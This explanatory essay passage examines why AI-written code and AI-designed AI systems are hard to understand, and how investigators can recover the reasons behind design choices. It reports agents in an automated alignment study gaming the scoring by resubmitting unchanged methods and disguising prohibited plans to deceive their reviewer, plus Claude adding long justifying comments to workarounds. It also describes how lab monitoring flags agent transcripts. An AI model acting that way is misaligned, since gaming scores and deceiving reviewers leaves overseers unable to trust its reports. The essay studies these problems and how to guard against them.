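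Programmers have noticed something similar. One writer in Tavantzis and colleagues' review complains that an AI system may "invent a confident-sounding reason" when it should admit that it doesn't know. While porting Bun, Claude began to add suspiciously long comments justifying its workarounds. Sumner told the copies of Claude reviewing the code to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph to justify it. He treated a long justification as a sign of bad code, which is sensible when writing one takes the author no effort.

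Saved reasoning can still be useful evidence. The mathematicians who studied the disproof of Erdős's conjecture found a hint in the model's written reasoning about why it had preferred a more awkward family of number systems. A rule that someone wrote before the model produced the code is better evidence. Sumner's guide to translating Zig predates most of the Rust code, and the reviewing copies checked the code against it. If a line follows the guide, the guide is probably part of the reason for it.

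A model's after-the-fact explanation of code may include a claim about what the code does, which people can test. Suppose an AI-written shop program waits 30 seconds before retrying a failed payment, and a model later gives the explanation that the wait prevents the shop from charging customers twice. A programmer shortens the wait to one second in a test system and simulates 1,000 failed payments. No customer pays twice, because each payment carries a number that the card company uses to reject repeats. So the wait isn't needed to prevent double charges, at least in the cases she tried. This mistaken reason may have influenced the model that wrote the code, or 30 seconds may have been common in its training code. She can't find out which, but she doesn't need to know in order to choose a wait herself and record her reason for it.

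An accurate explanation helps only if people take it in. The agent in Balepur and colleagues' study summarised its work after each request and showed every change for review. But its users understood their code less well, and one wrote that with the agent, "I didn't have to think at all."

### Practices that people propose, and the evidence for them

The writers in Tavantzis and colleagues' review propose many remedies. They include the following:

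- Record the intent: write down what a change is for, why the team chose this approach and what it rejected, before merging the change into the main program.
- Keep changes small, so that nobody generates more code than they can review in one sitting.
- Require an explanation before merging. Someone has to explain how the code works, how it could fail and why it is built that way. In one version, the agent quizzes the programmer and blocks the change until she can answer.
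- Write part of the code by hand, especially the overall structure and anything that handles payments or deletes data.

Only the last of these has been tested almost directly. Oertel's participants knew their own code better than code they had prompted an AI to write, and Balepur's students understood more when they had to write most of the program, though they took longer and met fewer of the requirements. Researchers assigned people to these conditions, so a preference for writing code by hand is unlikely to explain the differences.

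The evidence that small changes and careful review help people understand AI-written code is only indirect. Students who accepted the agent's changes file by file scored 78 percent on Balepur's questions, compared with 62 percent for those who accepted them automatically. But the careful group also knew more about web programming beforehand, and each group had only six or seven people. Students also understood shorter programs better. Qiao and colleagues found that people who frequently checked the code as they worked understood it much better. None of these researchers told people to work in small steps and then measured how well they understood the code.

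None of them tested a quiz before merging either. Balepur's study suggests that one is feasible. A language model wrote questions about each student's own program, and two people who hadn't seen the code did no better than chance on a sample of them, so the questions seemed to require knowledge of the program. It is unknown whether having to pass such a quiz makes programmers understand more or only makes them better at quizzes. Tavantzis and colleagues leave the question of whether the practices work in real projects to future research. They also recommend against using scores to judge individuals, who might then hide what they don't know.

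Recording intent is the most disputed proposal. Storey reports that some practitioners consider it wasted effort because they think people can reconstruct whatever they need later. The water company's discount is a counterexample, because nobody could have reconstructed the promise to region 7 from the code. But a written reason helps only if someone acts on it. In Bun, Claude set the size of part of a list to 64, instead of the original 2,048, and noted in a comment that this was a placeholder until a later phase. The placeholder remained after the reviews and tests. Some users' projects then failed because Bun could track only about 270,000 long filenames instead of 8.4 million.

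Storey also warns against having AI write the documentation, because a team may then appear to understand the system when it doesn't. She suggests a simpler check that doesn't depend on documents. If programmers make a change expecting one result and see another, they don't understand that part of the system as well as they thought. A team can run this check deliberately by choosing a part that an AI wrote, having two people separately predict what a particular change will do, and then making the change on a test copy.

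## Which kind of opacity AI-designed AI has, part by part

Companies that build language models now use them to write training code, prepare data and run experiments for the next models. In *AI-designed AI*, other AI systems chose or wrote a substantial part of the system's code, architecture, training method or data. Its weights are opaque in the same way as any other network's. Its code may be readable even though nobody has read it, and the reasons for its design may still be available in a log. Each part therefore needs a separate diagnosis, as with the bank's payment program and its fraud detector.

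### How much of the design work AI systems do

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, reports that Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code merged into the company's codebase that May, up from low single digits before February 2025. The figure counts lines across the whole codebase, so it doesn't show how much of the code for training new models Claude wrote.

In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* added a measure of AI involvement in the company's research work. The measure uses a scale from the research organisation Epoch AI that runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (full autonomy), according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* At AL4, Claude "leads", meaning it can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. Anthropic put 26 percent of its AI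 research and development at this level in August, up from less than 1 percent in February, and none at AL5.

The same month, OpenAI announced that it had an automated "research intern". OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, the company's research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. But people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

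The companies reported these figures themselves. Anthropic compiled its index from internal records such as Slack messages, and Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* notes that the company acknowledges that there is no standard method and that having AI evaluate AI-generated work carries risks. OpenAI calls its measurements preliminary and also used an AI classifier to judge whether tasks had succeeded. *When AI Builds AI*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, says the evidence on this subject depends almost entirely on patchy, voluntary releases by companies.

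The one outside check so far is *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that had access to the company's internal data and staff. According to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR's central estimate is that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. METR also thinks AI doing research was probably responsible for most of the increase. However, Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR found most informative, so readers can't check how METR reached these conclusions. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defends the redactions as a way to avoid showing other developers how to go faster.

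People still direct the work. At OpenAI they set research priorities, judge which results to pursue and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system. High-level planning makes up a minimal fraction of what the agents write. McCandlish reports METR's conclusion that AI can't yet independently make the most important contributions to model training.

Anthropic also tested this kind of judgement on its researchers' past sessions. Another copy of Claude, which knew how each session had ended, judged the models' proposals. In 129 cases where a researcher had taken a detour, Anthropic's best model proposed a better next step 64 percent of the time. Where the researcher's next step had been good, the models did better only about 20 percent of the time. So people at these companies can usually explain what a project was for, but are less likely to be able to explain every choice the agents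 made.

### Architectures and training methods that searches have found

Automated design of learning systems is older than language models that write code. Zhao and colleagues mention AutoML-Zero, which Google researchers published in 2020. It evolved complete learning algorithms from basic mathematical operations and rediscovered small neural networks trained by backpropagation, the standard way to work out how to adjust each weight. The researchers could explain that result because they already knew the method.

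In 2021 David So and colleagues at Google searched for a better transformer and called the winning design Primer. They attributed most of its advantage to squaring the output of a simple function inside the network and adding a step that mixes the values at neighbouring positions in the text. An engineer can understand both changes in a few minutes and test each by removing it, but it is harder to say why squaring should help.

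The best-documented recent case is in *alignment*, the attempt to make AI systems behave as people intend. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, gave agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 ten known faults to reduce in small language models. One was sycophancy, or giving in to a user's mistaken belief. Each agent read the literature, proposed a training method, trained the model for about 30 minutes on one processor, checked the model's score and tried again, for up to 48 hours.

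People chose the faults and the scoring. For each test, the score was

(result after training − result before) ÷ (perfect result − result before),

and the agents had to raise the geometric mean of the scores on three to five tests. A method that closed 60 percent of the gap on two tests and none of it on a third would have an ordinary average of 40 percent but a geometric mean of zero. An agent therefore couldn't do well by ignoring one of the tests.

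The agents' best methods outperformed the best ideas from 28 experienced researchers on all seven faults for which the researchers had submitted ideas. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison, because the researchers couldn't test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 scored methods.

Specialists can explain these methods in general terms. For sycophancy, 98 percent of the methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers. For power seeking, 95 percent used preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. People developed both techniques in earlier research. When the researchers required two additional agents to accept only ideas a language model rated as novel, the winning methods were more unusual. In later conversations designed to provoke each fault, the novel method did much better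 on power seeking but worse on sycophancy.

Chen and colleagues also had Claude Sonnet 5 choose training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a somewhat more capable model. Sonnet 5 could change only the data. In about 60 hours, it tested more than 50 solutions, and the best one used about 2,400 examples made from simple templates and public datasets. Trained on these examples, the early version scored 65 percent on an alignment audit, compared with 72 percent for the version Anthropic released after its full alignment training.

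However, people can't assume that a result will hold elsewhere just because the methods behind it are familiar. In another project that Anthropic describes, agents designed every experiment on how a weak model could supervise a stronger one. They closed 97 percent of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the strong model's best, whereas two human researchers had closed 23 percent in about a week. People could describe what the agents had done, but the result didn't transfer cleanly to production-scale models.

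### Five parts and five diagnoses

The table divides an AI-designed system into parts that require different methods. A *grader* is a program or model that scores a network's answers to guide training or to decide which version to keep.

| Part | Did a person ever understand it? | What records can survive | Which procedure applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training code | In part, since nobody may have read all of it | Code, tests, change history, prompts | Design recovery, as for legacy code |
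| Architecture and learning rule | Usually, if they consist of familiar components | Specification, earlier versions, test results | Remove or replace components and retrain |
| Training data and graders | The instructions, yes, but not every example or score | Data, the scripts that made them, grader instructions, scores | Sample, search, and test the grader on chosen cases |
| Weights | No | Final weights and saved earlier versions | Interpretability, with tests of its accounts |
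| Why this design and not another | The goal, usually, but not every choice | Logs, write-ups, scores of rejected designs | Ask people, read the logs, repeat the comparison |

**Training code** resembles the Rust version of Bun. Agents write it in ordinary programming languages, so an investigator can run it and trace data through it. Many Anthropic employees think Claude's code is now about as good as their colleagues', including in how well another engineer could understand it and build on it. People can therefore come to understand the code, but someone still has to read it.

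Errors in training code can also be harder to notice than errors in a billing program. If a line accidentally skips every hundredth example, the program may still finish normally and produce a slightly worse model. A good characterization test trains the same tiny network with the old and new code, using the same data and random numbers, and compares the weights after a few steps. In a related task, Anthropic asks each new model to make a small training program run as fast as possible while still passing fixed correctness checks. Claude Mythos Preview made the program run about 52 times as fast in April 2026. Someone who later has to change such a sped-up program may need the original version to understand it.

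Most architectures are easier to explain than the code around them, because their designers tend to combine parts that already have names. An investigator can test a part by training a small network without it and measuring the difference, although parts may interact and a small network may not behave like a large one. A learning rule that is itself a neural network, like the one Oh and colleagues found by search, has the same kind of opacity as the weights.

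Training data are opaque mostly because of their length. A person can understand each example but can't read them all. How serious this is depends on the design. Reading the 2,400 examples that Claude Sonnet 5 chose would take one person 40 hours, at a minute each. Chen and colleagues contrast them with the more than 1.4 million human comparisons used to train Llama 2-Chat, a language model from Meta. Reading those at the same speed would take almost 12 years of full-time work. Here the data an AI chose were easier to inspect than data people had produced, though the AI's examples covered only ten faults and were added to earlier training.

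Researchers have to train the model with and without some of the examples to measure their combined effect on the weights, because reading the examples doesn't reveal it. A grader that is a language model has readable instructions but opaque weights, so someone may know that the instructions call for "clear answers" without knowing that the grader gives higher scores to short ones.

**Weights** are a case of never-held understanding, whether a person or an AI wrote the training program. Interpretability methods apply to them as to any other network's weights, and so far explain only parts of large models.

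The last row of the table mixes several questions. The company's staff can explain why it wanted a less sycophantic model. There is usually a record of why one candidate won, since the search kept the one with the highest score. The reason an agent proposed that candidate may be in its notes, or it may depend on weights that nobody has interpreted.

Sometimes a winning design has no advantage to explain. Suppose 150 methods would all score 0.40 on a perfect test, but chance shifts each measured score, with a standard deviation of 0.02. The highest measured score will then be about 0.45. An investigator who asks what made that method better will probably find some feature that looks like a reason. To guard against this, she can retrain the winner and a few of the losers with different random numbers before she tries to explain the result. The agents in Chen and colleagues' study sometimes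 exploited this kind of luck. Of the 39 methods that the researchers excluded for cheating, 26 were unchanged methods that an agent had resubmitted to get another chance at a higher score.

### Whether it matters that the designers are machines

Someone could argue that using machines as designers changes little about opacity. Zednik's point that developers typically don't choose the final values of the weights applies equally if the developers are agents. He was discussing human developers, so extending the point to AI designers is an inference, but it is sound within its limits. A bank's fraud detector doesn't become less transparent when an agent starts the training run instead of an engineer.

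Only the weights are opaque because people never understood them. People used to understand the training recipe, which Lillicrap and Kording considered the main thing to know about a network. If AI agents write much of the recipe and nobody studies it, people lose that understanding, though they may be able to recover it.

Park holds that automation could change a great deal, because he regards understanding as a capacity that people keep only by training and practice, which an archive can't preserve. If the people with the necessary judgement disappear, he writes, no one will be able to read the books that remain. He is writing about mathematics, but the same applies to reading weights, as the network that added on a clock showed.

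Some changes inside the laboratories fit his worry. OpenAI reports that several teams used to hold office hours to help researchers whose experiments had gone wrong. Attendance fell in 2026, and one team has stopped holding them. This removed a bottleneck, as the company says, but engineers also learn how a system fails by helping colleagues repair it. One Anthropic employee says there are days when everything breaks and "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore."

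These accounts are anecdotes, and neither company has published a measurement of whether its researchers understand their systems less well than before. Some researchers may now know less about debugging but have a broader view of the research. Still, the experiments on AI-assisted programming make a loss of understanding plausible. Anthropic thinks misalignment in today's models could compound as those models build their successors, becoming more frequent and less understood.

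Others see a chance to make AI systems less opaque. Van Stein and colleagues propose a cycle in which each search builds on an explanation of the previous search's results. Explanations would then be useful to the designers themselves, so a company would have a reason to pay for them even if no regulator asked for them.

Chen and colleagues' project shows that detailed records are practical. Before each training run, the agent had to write a short paper giving the method's motivation, objective, data and settings. The system froze this text before any results came in, so the agent couldn't invent a reason to fit them. An AI monitor then compared the paper with the code and rejected the paper if the two differed materially or if the paper left out something needed to repeat the run. The project produced these papers for 1,601 methods, including the ones that failed, whereas few human teams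 write down their reasons for every idea they abandon.

An agent can still write a misleading paper. In eight of the 39 cases of cheating, the agent tried to deceive the reviewer by disguising a prohibited plan. The researchers found these attempts by examining the agents' reasoning and actions afterwards, and none of the disguised methods became a reported result. But they caution that their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection. An investigator should therefore keep the full record of what an agent did and treat its paper as one piece of evidence.

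The larger problem is finding people to read the records. About 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform in August 2026. Mint reports that a monitoring system flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and that about 50 of the highest-priority cases reach a person. This is reasonable for catching dangerous actions, which is the system's purpose, but it leaves nearly all of the agents' design decisions unread. Someone can learn from a log later if she knows what to search for.

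Companies could also tell agents to prefer designs that people can follow. But Zhao and colleagues caution that the best-performing algorithm may not be the most explainable, and that a scientist who has to explain everything while still experimenting may avoid the least intuitive discoveries.

However, keeping methods legible may lower their scores less than that suggests. Chen and colleagues had a language model rate the complexity of each method from 1 to 100 and found that it rose during every search. Scores rose too, but among methods from the same stage of a search, the link between complexity and score was weaker or even reversed. Some of the added complexity may therefore have done nothing, like the unused connections in Thompson's circuit. A team could ask its agents to remove parts of the winning method until the score drops, and keep the simplest version that still works.

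The understanding may also already exist, but in a machine. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, comes close to this view in his newsletter, where he describes mostly automated researchers producing results "which need to then be understood by humans". The task would then be to explain to people what the machine understands and check that they have understood it correctly. This succeeded with the disproof of Erdős's conjecture.

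It is unclear how much a designing model understands beyond what it writes down. The agents in Chen and colleagues' project began each attempt in a fresh session and carried knowledge forward through a memory file, a shared forum, a leaderboard and copies of the code, all of which people can read. When the researchers removed the forum in a single trial, the agents closed 17.1 percent of the gap on sycophancy instead of 23.3 percent. One trial can't establish the size of the effect, but it suggests that part of what the agents knew was in the written record. Any further understanding would be in the model's weights, and interpretability is the only direct way to look for it there.

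Checking the work is harder than passing it on. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) that automated alignment research could look convincing and still contain critical errors that both people and agents miss, even if no agent is trying to sabotage it. They expect this where the task is vague and good work is hard to recognise. This is less of a problem for a proof, or for the ten faults in Chen and colleagues' study, which already had tests. A claim that a new model has no *unknown* faults is much harder to check.

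Park proposes that AI systems doing important reasoning should state their decisive claims in a form that a computer can verify. For an AI-designed system, this would work for only some claims. A program can confirm that no test question appears word for word in the training data, but not that the data made the model more honest, because nobody has a formal definition of honesty that covers the cases people care about. Park also warns that a valid proof can start from false premises or answer the wrong question.

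### When the designing model is retired

Companies often replace their models, so the model that designed part of a system may be out of service when somebody needs to know the reason for a design choice. The consequences below are inferences from how such models work and how organisations lose knowledge.

If a company switches off a model that no person ever understood, an investigator would be in much the same position as the programmer with the water company's discount, although strictly speaking nobody has lost any understanding. A particular line of the design had a cause, and perhaps a sensible reason, that may still be recorded in a file, so it makes sense for the investigator to search for it.

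She might have one advantage over the programmer. If a company keeps a retired model's weights, its tools and the full text of the session, investigators can rerun the model's decision with one thing changed. People could ask Ruth Hale what she remembered, but they couldn't find out what she would have done in 1994 if the consumer council had never complained.

Suppose an agent left all poetry out of a training set, and its instructions included a sentence about avoiding copyrighted text. An investigator reruns the decision 100 times with that sentence and 100 times without it. The agent leaves out the poetry 80 times with the sentence and 15 times without it. This is good evidence that the sentence influenced the choice, and it doesn't depend on the agent's own explanation, which might be wrong.

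If the company has deleted the designing model's weights, only the transcript remains, and the transcript may not contain the reason for the choice. If the company has deleted the transcript too, the investigator can still study what the choice does, but the reason is as hard to recover as that of a programmer who died without leaving notes.

The problem could build up over generations. If one model writes examples for a second, which writes the grader for a third, a behavior of the third may trace back to a sentence that someone gave the first. To trace it, an investigator would need records of every step. The investigator would also need the people who supervised the work, because they may remember why they rejected a proposal that seemed better on paper. That knowledge can be lost when they change jobs.

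### A hypothetical case: the missing penalty clauses

Suppose a company releases a new language model that customers use to summarise contracts. The old model left out penalty clauses in 1 percent of summaries, and the new one leaves them out in 12 percent. Agents based on the old model, which the company has since retired, wrote most of the new model's training code, many of its examples and the instructions for its graders. An investigator has to decide what to examine first.

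She begins by stopping the automatic deletion of logs, which would otherwise start in a week. Then she spends an hour with the two people who supervised the project. They tell her that nobody had asked for shorter or milder contracts and that the architecture is the same as before, which makes it an unlikely cause.

The company saved 64 versions of the model during training. She tests the middle one on 500 contracts, then the middle of whichever half must contain the change, and so on. If the fault appeared once and stayed, she needs at most six tests to find it, since 2⁶ = 64. The fault rate jumps from 1 to 12 percent during the last stage of training, when the agents introduced a new grader, new examples and some code changes.

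Her rough estimates for these are:

| Possible cause | Chance that it is responsible | Days to check | Chance divided by days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grader | 30% | 1 | 0.30 |
| New examples | 50% | 5 | 0.10 |
| Changes to the code | 20% | 4 | 0.05 |

The examples are the likeliest cause, but they aren't the best place to start. If there is a single cause and each check would reveal it, starting with the grader and leaving the code until last takes an average of

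1 + (0.7 × 5) + (0.2 × 4) = 5.3 days.

If she starts with the examples, the average is

5 + (0.5 × 1) + (0.2 × 4) = 6.3 days.

She should work down the last column to keep the average as low as possible. Her percentages are guesses, but the grader would still come first if its chance were half as large and the other two shared the difference.

She writes 200 pairs of summaries, identical except that only one in each pair mentions a penalty. In 150 pairs, the grader gives the higher score to the summary without the penalty. Its instructions contain the sentence "Mark down alarming details that the user did not ask for." In the agent's log, she finds that an earlier version of the model had frightened patients by listing rare complications of routine operations, and that the agent had added the sentence to prevent this. Neither the agent's notes nor the supervisors' comments mention contracts.

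The investigator limits the sentence to medical questions and repeats the last stage of training. The model now omits penalties in 1 percent of summaries. She also repeats the stage with the original sentence and different random numbers, and the rate is 11 percent. Retraining alone therefore doesn't explain the improvement.

Without the log, she could still have found the sentence and seen its effect. But she wouldn't have known about the patients, and might have deleted it. The contracts would then have improved, but some weeks later the hospital would have started complaining again.

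She hasn't had to interpret the weights, and starting with them would have been a mistake. Even if the analysis had succeeded, she might have learned only that certain features suppress mentions of penalties, not which sentence was responsible. She would have had more reason to start with the weights if the company had kept no earlier versions and couldn't afford to retrain.

A customer's lawyer then asks whether the faulty model had noticed the penalty clauses and withheld them, or had failed to notice them. The investigator can't answer this from the logs, because no designer decided it. When she asks the model directly about the same contracts, it identifies the penalties correctly in almost every case. This shows that it could find them when asked, but not what happened inside it while it was writing a summary. To learn that, she has to search the network's internal activity for features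 that respond to penalty clauses and check whether they are active when the summary leaves a penalty out.
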